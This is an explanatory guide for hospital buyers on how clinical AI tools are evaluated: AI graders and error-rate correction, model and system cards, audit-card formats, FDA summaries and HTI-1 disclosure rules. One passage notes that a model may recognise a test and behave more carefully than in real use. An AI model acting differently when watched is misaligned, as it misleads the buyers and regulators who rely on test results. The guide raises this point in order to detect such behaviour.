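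More detailed instructions may make an AI model's grading worse. When Pakull and colleagues added explicit rules for each criterion, every individual grader's scores moved further from the experts' scores. The same rules helped most of the graders find errors in patient letters, so a vendor can't assume that a prompt that works for one task will work for another.

A grader can flag more faulty texts without getting better at distinguishing them from error-free ones. When Fox and colleagues told a grader to check that clinical texts were complete as well as accurate, the share of faulty texts it flagged rose from 88% to 97%, but the share of error-free texts it flagged also rose, from 53% to 73%.

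### Correcting the reported rate

A vendor can correct the error rate from an AI grader if it knows how often the grader is wrong. It needs a sample that people have also checked, from which it can calculate the grader's sensitivity (the share of real errors it flags) and specificity (the share of correct outputs it doesn't flag).

The outputs a grader flags are a mixture of real errors it caught and correct outputs it wrongly flagged:

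flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader catches half of real errors, wrongly flags 0.5% of correct outputs, and produces a measured error rate of 2%. The true rate is (0.02 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.015 / 0.495, which is about 3%. In 10,000 outputs, about 303 would be errors. The grader would catch about 152 of them and wrongly flag about 48 correct outputs, for a total of 200 flags, or 2% of outputs.

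The correction can also lower the reported error rate. With this grader, a tool whose true error rate is below about 1% looks worse than it is, because the grader's false alarms outnumber the errors it misses.

The result depends heavily on specificity when errors are rare. If the grader in the example wrongly flagged 2% of correct outputs instead of 0.5%, false alarms alone would account for the whole reported rate, and the estimated true rate would be zero. A vendor therefore has to check plenty of correct outputs as well as faulty ones. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of the human-checked sample, and a vendor that reports a corrected rate should report the interval too. (Rare errors need larger samples, which matters when a buyer writes a contract.)

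The formula assumes that the human verdicts are right, although experts often disagree. It also requires a grader that does better than chance. The estimate becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1 (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds the condition that the human-checked sample be independent of the test sample.

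The assumption most likely to fail is that the grader has the same error rates in the test as in the human-checked sample. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested instructions meant to stop medical models from giving confident answers on too little evidence. When GPT-5.4-nano graded the answers, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. Three physicians reviewed samples of the answers. Against their verdicts, the grader had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%.

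A grader with that specificity wrongly flags 45% of safe answers, so it should never report a rate much below 45%. Putting the 24.7% into the formula gives an impossible true rate of minus 37%, so the specificity in the physicians' samples can't have held for the whole test, perhaps because Afrasyab had chosen some of the samples to include more unsafe or disputed answers. With Claude Sonnet 5 as a second grader, the instructions still helped, but the measured improvement was 13.1 percentage points instead of 24.7. A vendor that measured its grader on an older product, or on a different hospital's notes, could have the same problem without getting an obviously impossible number.

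### When AI also writes the tests

Vendors can also use AI to write the test cases, which is cheap and avoids exposing patients' or clients' records, but the cases then need checking. *MeditronFO* describes a clinician's audit of 60 medical training questions, most of them AI-written. The clinician rejected ten and found factual errors in six. Two AI graders reviewed the same questions, and each caught only three of those six. These were training questions, but a vendor runs the same risk of missing errors if it has one model write its test and another approve it.

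Fox and colleagues also used models to build their pairs of notes, and their checks found many problems. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note passed review. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Two models' ratings of the clinical importance of the same details barely agreed (kappa 0.177) until the researchers gave graders a written scale.

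Red teaming means searching for failures with prompts designed to provoke them. An AI model can also write these attacks, and a grader then decides whether each one succeeded based on the tool's response. A low success rate may mean that the tool is robust, or that the attacks were weak or the grader missed failures. The vendor should say how many attempts the attacking model made and whether it could adapt after each refusal.

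The tool's underlying model may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than it would in normal use. Tidy, AI-written cases may make a test easier to recognise. A grader that reads only the test outputs can't detect this change in behaviour, so a vendor should also grade a sample of outputs from real use with the same rubric and report any difference in the results.

### What to ask for

When an AI model did the grading, a buyer should ask the vendor for:

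- the grader's name and exact version, and whether it changed between any results the vendor compares;
- whether the grader comes from the same model family as the tool, or as the model that wrote the test cases;
- the full rubric and grading instructions, and a list of the documents the grader could see;
- the size of the human-checked sample, how the vendor chose it, who checked it, and whether they could see the grader's verdicts;
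- the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each failure category, with the counts behind them: errors flagged, errors missed, correct outputs flagged and correct outputs passed.

A vendor may offer a single agreement percentage in place of those counts. If 2% of a tool's outputs contain errors, a grader that never flags anything will agree with the human reviewers 98% of the time.

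## What do model cards and system cards say about testing?

A vendor may answer questions like these by forwarding the model card or system card for the general model inside its tool. System cards are longer than model cards, and upstream developers usually publish them with a new model to describe its safety testing. Both can be useful, but they leave out much about who tested what.

### The original model card

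Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They were mainly worried about models that work well for some people and badly for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and the documentation for such systems gave users very little warning.

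"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

In the evaluation data section of a model card, the developer names the test datasets, explains why it chose them and describes how it prepared them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted these datasets to be public and to include hard cases as well as typical ones. In the metrics section, the developer justifies its measures and decision thresholds and explains how it estimated the uncertainty in its results. It then breaks the results down by group, such as age or skin type, and by combinations of groups, because a model can perform acceptably for women overall and for older people overall but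 poorly for older women.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. One covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The other card covers a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better.

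The format therefore handles failure categories well. It also has some room for known failures, since the version field is partly meant to match known bugs to the right version. But it has no field for who ran the tests, who paid for them or what access the testers had. The card names the model's developer, partly so that readers can spot conflicts of interest, and the developer may mention an outside review under ethical considerations. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and suggested supplementing cards with third-party audits.

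### What developers fill in

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in October 2022. Only 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to check every card for the standard sections. Developers had filled in the training section on 74.3% of the cards, limitations on 17.4%, evaluation on 15.4% and environmental impact on 2.0%.

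Even completed sections could contain little information. The software recognised test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were more likely to have these sections, with 47% including an evaluation section and 39% a limitations section. However, 89.2% of those limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production". This may protect the developer, but a hospital can't learn from it what goes wrong.

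One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, also wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models, so developers have some commercial reason to publish a card. The experiment also shows that someone can write a card without having built or tested the model.

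These figures are four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a newer check of 100 Hugging Face cards, more than 90% of which included evaluation metrics. The two studies selected and counted cards differently, so the jump from 15.4% doesn't measure progress. About four in ten of the newer cards didn't mention any unsuitable uses for the model.

Most of those cards belong to small projects. Professional tools are more likely to run on models from the 13 large companies that *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a yes-or-no judgement about whether the company discloses a particular piece of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may reflect harder indicators, since only nine stayed the same.

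Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could help customers sue.

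The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This undercuts the argument, made by one company that declined to take part, that such transparency is not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies.

Outsiders generally report their tests in more detail than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 later sources, mostly from third parties, on topics such as bias, privacy and unequal performance. On a scale from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result), the developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the third-party ones 2.64. The comparison favors third parties because the researchers found their reports by searching for evaluations of these topics, whereas a release report that skipped a topic scored zero.

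*Evaluation Cards*, the 2026 project in which Reuel and colleagues gathered public test results, allows a fairer comparison. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The researchers checked whether each had published basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. On average, outsiders had published 16.6% of these settings and developers none, so a buyer could rarely have repeated either party's test.

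### Outside testers in system cards

In the 2025 index, AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI named the parties they had contracted to evaluate risks, while Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published by developers and outside bodies between late 2023 and early 2025. For each kind of information, a report got 0 for nothing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The scores measure how fully a report describes the testing, not how good the testing was.

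The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested, 0.75 for who the testers were, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, the researchers' term for how the testers were chosen and paid. Only seven reports specified resources such as the level of access to the model, computing power or time. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these tended to concern people hired to provide a human comparison, not the main evaluators.

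Three of the 20 reports cover OpenAI's 2024 model o1. One is OpenAI's system card, one is by METR, and one is by the British and American governments' AI safety institutes.

| Report on o1 | Who tested | What they tested | Method | Access and resources | Selection and pay | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| METR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
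| Government institutes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

OpenAI's card partly answers the buyer's first question, who evaluated the model, but leaves out how the testers were chosen and paid. It also partly answers the second, which failures the tests covered. The scores don't answer the third, which failures are known, because Staufer and colleagues scored the card's discussion of the test's limits, not of the model's faults. They found that OpenAI discussed restricted subject matter, such as classified information, but did not discuss any substantial weaknesses in its procedures. The government report gave more detail on scope and limits but also left out how testers were chosen and paid. Developers have released many models since o1, so a buyer should look at the card for the exact model in the tool.

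Several developers leave many details of their evaluations out of their public cards but share them with particular organisations, such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). In the 2025 index, only IBM had published the code and prompts an outsider would need to rerun its risk tests.

### Why the model's card doesn't cover the tool

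The discharge-summary tool could fail because of something its vendor added, even if the vendor forwards an excellent system card for the model the tool uses.

Tests of the model alone would miss faults that come from the rest of the vendor's tool. The vendor may prompt the model for a summary so short that it leaves out the patient's allergies. Most tools that summarize patient records also use retrieval, a step that selects which parts of the record the model reads. If that step skips the page with the penicillin allergy, even a perfect model can't mention it. A filter meant to block discussion of overdoses might delete the sentence explaining that an overdose brought the patient to hospital.

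The model can also change after the developer writes the card. Six of the 13 companies in the index (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which can make it hard for a vendor to be sure which version it is using. Developers may also serve customers a compressed copy of a model, which is cheaper to run but may not behave exactly like the original, so the index checks whether they disclose this.

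Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to state what would make their results obsolete, such as substantial further training, a changed component or a new setting. None of the 20 reports included this information. A vendor that builds a medical tool on a general model always puts that model in a new setting, and usually adds new components.

Professional use also differs from test conditions. A tester reads each answer closely, while a doctor with ten patients to discharge may skim. A lawyer may keep rephrasing a question until the tool agrees. The social-impact study by Reuel and colleagues left out finished products partly because testing them requires knowing how people will use them, which the developers of general models often don't know.

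The upstream card is still worth requesting. If it shows that the model tends to invent references, the buyer can ask what the vendor did about that and how often the finished tool still does it. Some cards, such as the FDA's sample card for medical devices, describe finished products, but the vendor has to fill those in from its own tests.

### Formats that record the evaluation

Several groups have proposed documents that describe an evaluation as well as the model. The audit card that Staufer and colleagues designed comes closest to recording evaluation provenance. It covers:

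- the evaluators' expertise and background;
- what they tested, for what purpose, and whether they will repeat the test;
- their method;
- their access to the model, computing power, time and funding;
- how they were selected and paid;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections.

Evaluators also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits. They can put all this in a section of an ordinary system card and redact anything confidential. Staufer and colleagues concede that the extra paperwork could burden small organisations and that readers would still have trouble verifying what the evaluators disclose.

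*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is more specific but much narrower. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of excellent reporting, but no criterion covers omitted allergies or invented case law.

*Eval Factsheets* (2025) offers a questionnaire about the test itself, covering its context, scope, structure, method and alignment. The paper includes worked examples for ImageNet (image recognition), HumanEval (programming) and MT-Bench (in which an AI model grades chatbots' answers). If a vendor's brochure cites a benchmark, a completed factsheet could help the buyer understand what it measures.

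*Evaluation Cards* avoids most of the form-filling by collecting results that are already public. It labels each result as first-party, third-party or collaborative, but relies on the reporting party to declare that relationship honestly. A plain-language view for non-specialists shows, for example, when nobody has documented how the model was prompted.

This last format is in use, with results from 30 organisations. The evidence that developers have adopted the others is much weaker. Researchers have used audit cards and STREAM to assess existing reports, but that doesn't show that developers use either format. The three reports in the STREAM comparison were published before the standard was. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues describe most reporting formats as proposals that haven't been put into practice, and attribute this partly to forms that duplicate work developers already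 do for their model and system cards.

Buyers may be able to change that. In the social-impact study, an interviewee from a for-profit developer said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If a hospital won't buy a tool without a completed audit card, the vendor has the first two of those reasons to run evaluations.

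## What do FDA documents reveal about how a medical AI device was tested?

A company can't sell software for reading mammograms in the US until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorises it. The company therefore has to prepare evidence about the finished product whether or not a hospital asks for it. For most authorised devices, the FDA then publishes a free summary of the evidence. But these summaries cover only part of the clinical AI on the market, and many contain little about testing.

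### Which clinical AI the FDA reviews

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and a guide from CITI Program, a research-training provider, describe the test. Software for health professionals falls outside the definition if it meets four criteria:

- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment;
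- it works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references;
- it supports the professional's decision with recommendations and doesn't drive it;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

The first criterion keeps AI that reads scans or heart tracings under FDA review. A tool that answers doctors' questions and shows the guidelines behind each answer has a good chance of meeting all four criteria. Software that advises patients or caregivers is generally a device. The FDA may never review a tool that only drafts discharge summaries.

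On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria with a looser version. Software that gave a single recommendation used to fail the third criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so in practice the vendor makes the first judgement.

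The new version also no longer treats support for "time-critical decision making" as a feature that makes software a device, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*. This could help vendors of tools such as sepsis alerts, but a score whose basis doctors can't review would still fail the fourth criterion. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual for the FDA to make changes this large without public comment.

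A vendor that says its tool doesn't need FDA clearance may well be right. In that case there is no FDA submission or public summary, and a hospital has to get its evidence from the vendor or from disclosures required by other rules, such as those for certified health-record software. The hospital can at least ask the vendor to explain how the tool meets each of the four criteria.

### Three routes to market

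Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, so the manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route and usually applies to devices that could cause serious injury or illness.

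Nearly all medical AI devices authorised by the FDA go through the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and July 2023, of which 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through PMA. The 510(k) route doesn't require independent clinical evidence for every new device, and the predicate, the earlier device that the new one is compared with, may itself have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing. About a third of AI devices cleared this way descend from devices that didn't use AI.

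The FDA "clears" devices through the 510(k) route and "approves" them through PMA. A vendor that calls a 510(k) device "FDA approved" is claiming a stricter review than the device had.

### What the manufacturer files and what a buyer can read

The manufacturer's submission is much more detailed than the public summary. It can include study protocols, a risk assessment and a technical description of the model. The summary leaves out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

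A 510(k) manufacturer can also file a short statement instead of a summary. Federal regulations then require it to promise that it will send the safety and effectiveness information in its submission to anyone who asks, within 30 days of the request, except for trade secrets, confidential commercial information and patient identifiers. A hospital that finds only a statement should write to the company, because the reply may contain more than a summary would have.

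The labelling is a separate source, which for software includes the user manual and other written material that accompanies the product. It must give professionals adequate directions for safe use. Hospitals usually receive it with the product but can ask for it before they buy.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices is the easiest place to start. It had 1,357 entries by December 2025, about 78% of them in radiology. A buyer can use an entry's submission number to find the device's authorisation summary, then check that the device name, version and approved uses match what the vendor is offering. The FDA identifies AI devices from these summaries, so the list could miss a device whose summary doesn't mention AI.

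### The 2025 draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft of what it would like manufacturers to document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft recommends different levels of detail for each document:

| Subject | Submission to the FDA | Labelling | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Named clinical sites, dates, selection rules | Sources, study sites, sample size | Size, source, patient demographics |
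| Test design | Full protocol and statistical plan | Main design features and success criteria | How the company kept test data separate from training data |
| Results | All planned results, including subgroups | Accuracy measures with confidence intervals, including subgroups | Statistical confidence and uncertainty |
| Limitations | Limits of the data and model | All known limitations | Limitations of the model |
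| Model | Enough detail for an expert to build an equivalent | General description | Type of model |

Under the draft, manufacturers would keep test data away from the people developing the model and generally take it from different sites than the training data. A single test site would generally be inadequate, and at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If clinicians decide the correct answers, the submission should state how many there were, what qualifications they had, what information they could see and how much they disagreed. The manufacturer should also explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it will sell.

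Manufacturers should report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. They don't need to recruit enough people to prove performance in a subgroup unless they make a specific claim about that subgroup. A subgroup result may therefore be based on few patients, and a buyer should check its confidence interval before relying on it.

For devices that help clinicians interpret images, the draft favours reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without the device. Testing the software alone can't show whether clinicians accept its mistakes or ignore its correct warnings.

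One appendix to the draft has a sample model card, and another has a completed card for an invented product that screens heart tracings for "Disease X". The product's test covered 25,000 patients in five health systems and found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. At those rates, among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the tool would correctly flag 168, miss 32 and wrongly flag 136 healthy people. The card also discloses that the study excluded patients with pacemakers and that only 10% of participants were under 40.

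This is much better than "98% accurate", but it leaves some of a buyer's questions unanswered. The sample card has a line for "known biases or failure modes", but the completed card has no entry under that name and lists only general risks, such as wrong results in patients the device wasn't designed for. It does include a promise to send every customer anonymised reports of the device's successes and failures at other sites, which would be worth requesting from a real vendor.

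Neither card has a field for who ran the tests or who paid for them. But the sample card suggests giving a clinical trial number as evidence, and a buyer could use that number to look up the trial's sponsor.

The example also leaves unclear whether the test sites were separate from the training sites. The company trained the model on data from "Hospital A" and "Hospital B", and its test sites are labelled A to E. Either two of the five test sites also supplied training data, which goes against the draft's own general advice, or the labels are misleading. A buyer should ask a real vendor to list the training sites and test sites side by side.

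The draft is not binding, and even final guidance would only recommend these disclosures, although the underlying regulations on submissions, summaries and labelling are binding. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, which is for guidance the agency intends to publish "as resources permit". That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, and the FDA doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. A hospital can still use the draft as a checklist, and a vendor that followed it will already have the answers.

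### Changes after the published tests

A manufacturer may retrain or adjust a device after the FDA authorises it. Significant changes can require a new submission, but the manufacturer can ask the FDA to review some of them in advance through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA final guidance, August 2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

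Suppose the plan for the Disease X device allows the company to retrain it on data from more hospitals, as long as sensitivity stays above a set level. The company retrains it, runs the agreed tests and releases version 2. A hospital that looks up the original summary will still see a sensitivity of 84%, even though it is buying version 2, which has different test results.

These plans are sensible, because without them a company might delay a useful correction to avoid the paperwork. But the buyer has to ask whether the device has a plan, which changes the company has made under it, and how each new version performed. The device's unique identifier can help, since the FDA requires a new identifier for a new version of any device that must carry one.

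Few summaries mention a plan so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or about 28, had one. Some of the others may have had a plan that their summaries didn't mention.

When a device is built on a general model, the upstream developer may change the model without the vendor's involvement. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked for comments on how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one idea from the paper, a voluntary file in which an upstream developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model. Vendors could refer to the file in their own submissions. This might improve the FDA's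 review, but hospitals couldn't read the file.

### What public summaries leave out

Lin and colleagues checked what the public summaries of their 691 devices contained. Many lacked basic facts about the testing:

| Information | Share of devices without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Sensitivity | 76.0% |
| Number of study sites | 81.6% |
| Participants' demographics | 95.5% |
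| Results of a safety assessment | 71.8% |
| Results of a bias assessment | 91.3% |

Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was five to 374,160. Only 42 summaries mentioned any potential risk to health, such as an algorithm error or a user misreading the result.

A summary can also mention testing but give little detail. The safety description that Lin and colleagues excerpt for Hepatic VCAR, a GE product, lists risk analysis, design reviews, performance testing and safety testing. A buyer can't tell from that list how the product performed. The excerpt for THINQ, a brain-imaging product from CorticoMetrics, at least says that the company compared the product's output with images labelled by experts and checked whether repeat scans gave consistent results.

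Summaries included bias assessments for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 onward, but the share with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Only 15.5% of summaries for devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* searched only public information for clinical studies of the AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. According to a summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, 24% of the 903 devices had no clinical performance study. Of the studies found, only 8% were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data, and 2% were randomised trials.

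Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The other trials mostly measured accuracy.

The title overstates what the method can show. The researchers found trials through registration numbers on the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, so they would have missed any trial those pages didn't mention. They also counted just 12 devices with peer-reviewed publications, because they looked for papers linked to those trials. Lin and colleagues searched by product, manufacturer and institution names and found papers for 272 of their 691 devices. More than three devices probably have patient-outcome evidence, though nothing in either study suggests that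 the number is high.

None of these reviews had access to the confidential submissions. A missing sample size may mean that the company did no clinical study, or that it gave the number to the FDA but left it out of the summary. The FDA reviewer can tell which from the submission, but a hospital has to ask the company.

### What clearance tells a buyer about the evaluator

FDA clearance gives buyers more assurance than a percentage in a sales brochure, because someone outside the company has reviewed its evidence, with access to material that customers don't normally see. The reviewer can check whether the developers had access to the test data or the company changed the model after seeing the results.

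The manufacturer usually ran or commissioned the tests, so FDA clearance isn't the same as third-party evaluation. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found. Hospitals may have carried out some of these trials, but a buyer would still have to ask how much control the sponsor had.

The FDA is considering a larger role for outsiders in testing. In its 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it asks whether qualified third parties could maintain test datasets for these devices, run parts of the testing or provide expert clinicians to judge the results. The FDA states in the paper that it isn't proposing any change in policy. Comments closed on 19 October.

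For now, a hospital can ask the manufacturer for the performance-testing part of its submission. The FDA's confidentiality rules don't stop a company from showing its own documents to a customer, and the company can remove trade secrets or ask for a confidentiality agreement first. The study protocol and the names of the test sites are the most useful parts to request. The hospital should also ask who ran and paid for each study, since the submission may not include this.

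## What did US rules for health-record software require, and what remains?

Many clinical AI tools never go through FDA review. Some of them come to hospitals as part of the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required vendors of this software to disclose how they built and tested the predictive tools they supply with it. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

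### Why hospitals depend on certified software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department (HHS), certifies health-record software against a list of criteria. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals and doctors in certain Medicare programmes have to use certified software, according to the office's proposal to cut the criteria (ASTP/ONC, 2025, its longer name at the time). Few vendors can therefore do without a certificate. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* cites HHS figures showing that certified software supports the care provided by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

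The criteria have covered decision support since 2012, when ONC began requiring software to cite the source of its advice. In December 2023 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which extended this idea to AI. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes HTI-1 as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. Vendors had until the end of 2024 to comply.

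HTI-1 applied to technology that learns relationships from training data and supports a decision with a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis", according to the definition quoted in *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024). A sepsis alert clearly fits this definition, but a tool that only drafts discharge summaries fits less clearly, so a hospital buying such a drafting tool may never have received these disclosures.

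### What the vendor had to disclose

For each predictive tool, the record software had to have room for 31 source attributes, in nine groups. ONC's *Decision support interventions* gives the text. These are the attributes that say most about testing:

| Subject | What the vendor had to describe | Could it mark this unavailable? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Developer's name and contact details; who funded the tool's technical development | No |
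| Warnings | "Known risks, inappropriate settings, inappropriate uses, or known limitations" | No |
| Internal results | Validity and fairness on test data from the same source as the training data | No |
| External validation | Data source or setting, "party that conducted the external testing", patients' demographics, process | Yes |
| External results | Validity and fairness on data from elsewhere | Yes |
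| Effect on patients | References to studies of deaths, length of stay and other outcomes | Yes |
| Local results | Validity and fairness in local data | Yes |
| Monitoring | How, and how often, someone checks validity and fairness over time | No |
| Updates | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | Yes |

Of these attributes, the one identifying the external tester comes closest to evaluation provenance. It distinguishes external validation from third-party evaluation, because a vendor that tested its own model at a new hospital would have to name itself. But the funding attribute covers the tool's development, not the test, so a vendor could name a university as the tester without disclosing that it had paid for the test. The list also omits which version was tested and what access the tester had.

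It also doesn't require the vendor to disclose how the tester defined the outcome, which mattered a great deal in the dispute over Epic's first sepsis model. A vendor might have explained the definition under "process", but a hospital couldn't count on that.

Record vendors had to fill in the warnings line for every tool they supplied, which is more than the FDA's public summaries achieve. But the line is a single description that doesn't require vendors to state how often a failure happens, how serious it is or whether they have fixed it, so it falls well short of a list of known failures.

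The software had to let selected hospital staff change the recorded attributes and add new ones. For example, a hospital that had run a sepsis model for three months without showing its output to clinicians could store its own result beside the vendor's.

HTI-1 also required vendors to analyse each predictive tool they supplied for risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and to act to reduce those risks. Vendors also needed policies on how they acquired and used data. The criterion did not require them to give the analysis itself to the hospital.

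### Where the disclosures ran out

Record vendors had to provide complete, up-to-date descriptions only of tools they supplied as part of their own certified products. If a hospital bought a stroke-risk model from another company and connected it to the record, the record vendor didn't have to describe it, even if the score appeared on the same screen as the vendor's own alerts. The software had to provide fields for such a tool's attributes, but someone else had to fill them in. ONC considered requiring the software to show when another party's information was missing but decided against it, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. An empty field could therefore mean either that the tool was untested or that nobody had entered the information.

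This limit had less effect because hospitals get many of their models from their record vendor. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that about 65% used AI or predictive models, and 79% of those used models from their record vendor.

A more serious problem for buyers, shown in the last column of the table, is that a vendor could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, including all four on external validation and both on external results. A vendor that had tested a model only on patients set aside from its development hospitals could report that result, mark the external fields unavailable and still comply. A careful buyer can learn from "not available" that the vendor has no external test to describe, but HTI-1 didn't require anyone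 to run one.

The attributes were also awkward to get before purchase, because hospitals read them through the software. A hospital still comparing products had to ask each vendor for a copy.

### The decision to drop them

ONC proposed removing the attributes in December 2025 and released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. Its main effective date is 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office. The rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. According to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), the decision-support criterion loses the source attributes for predictive tools, the duty to keep them up to date, and the risk-management duty.

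Federal rules will require the attributes for about three more weeks. A hospital that uses its record vendor's models should save a copy of each model's attributes now, since vendors may later remove them or stop updating them.

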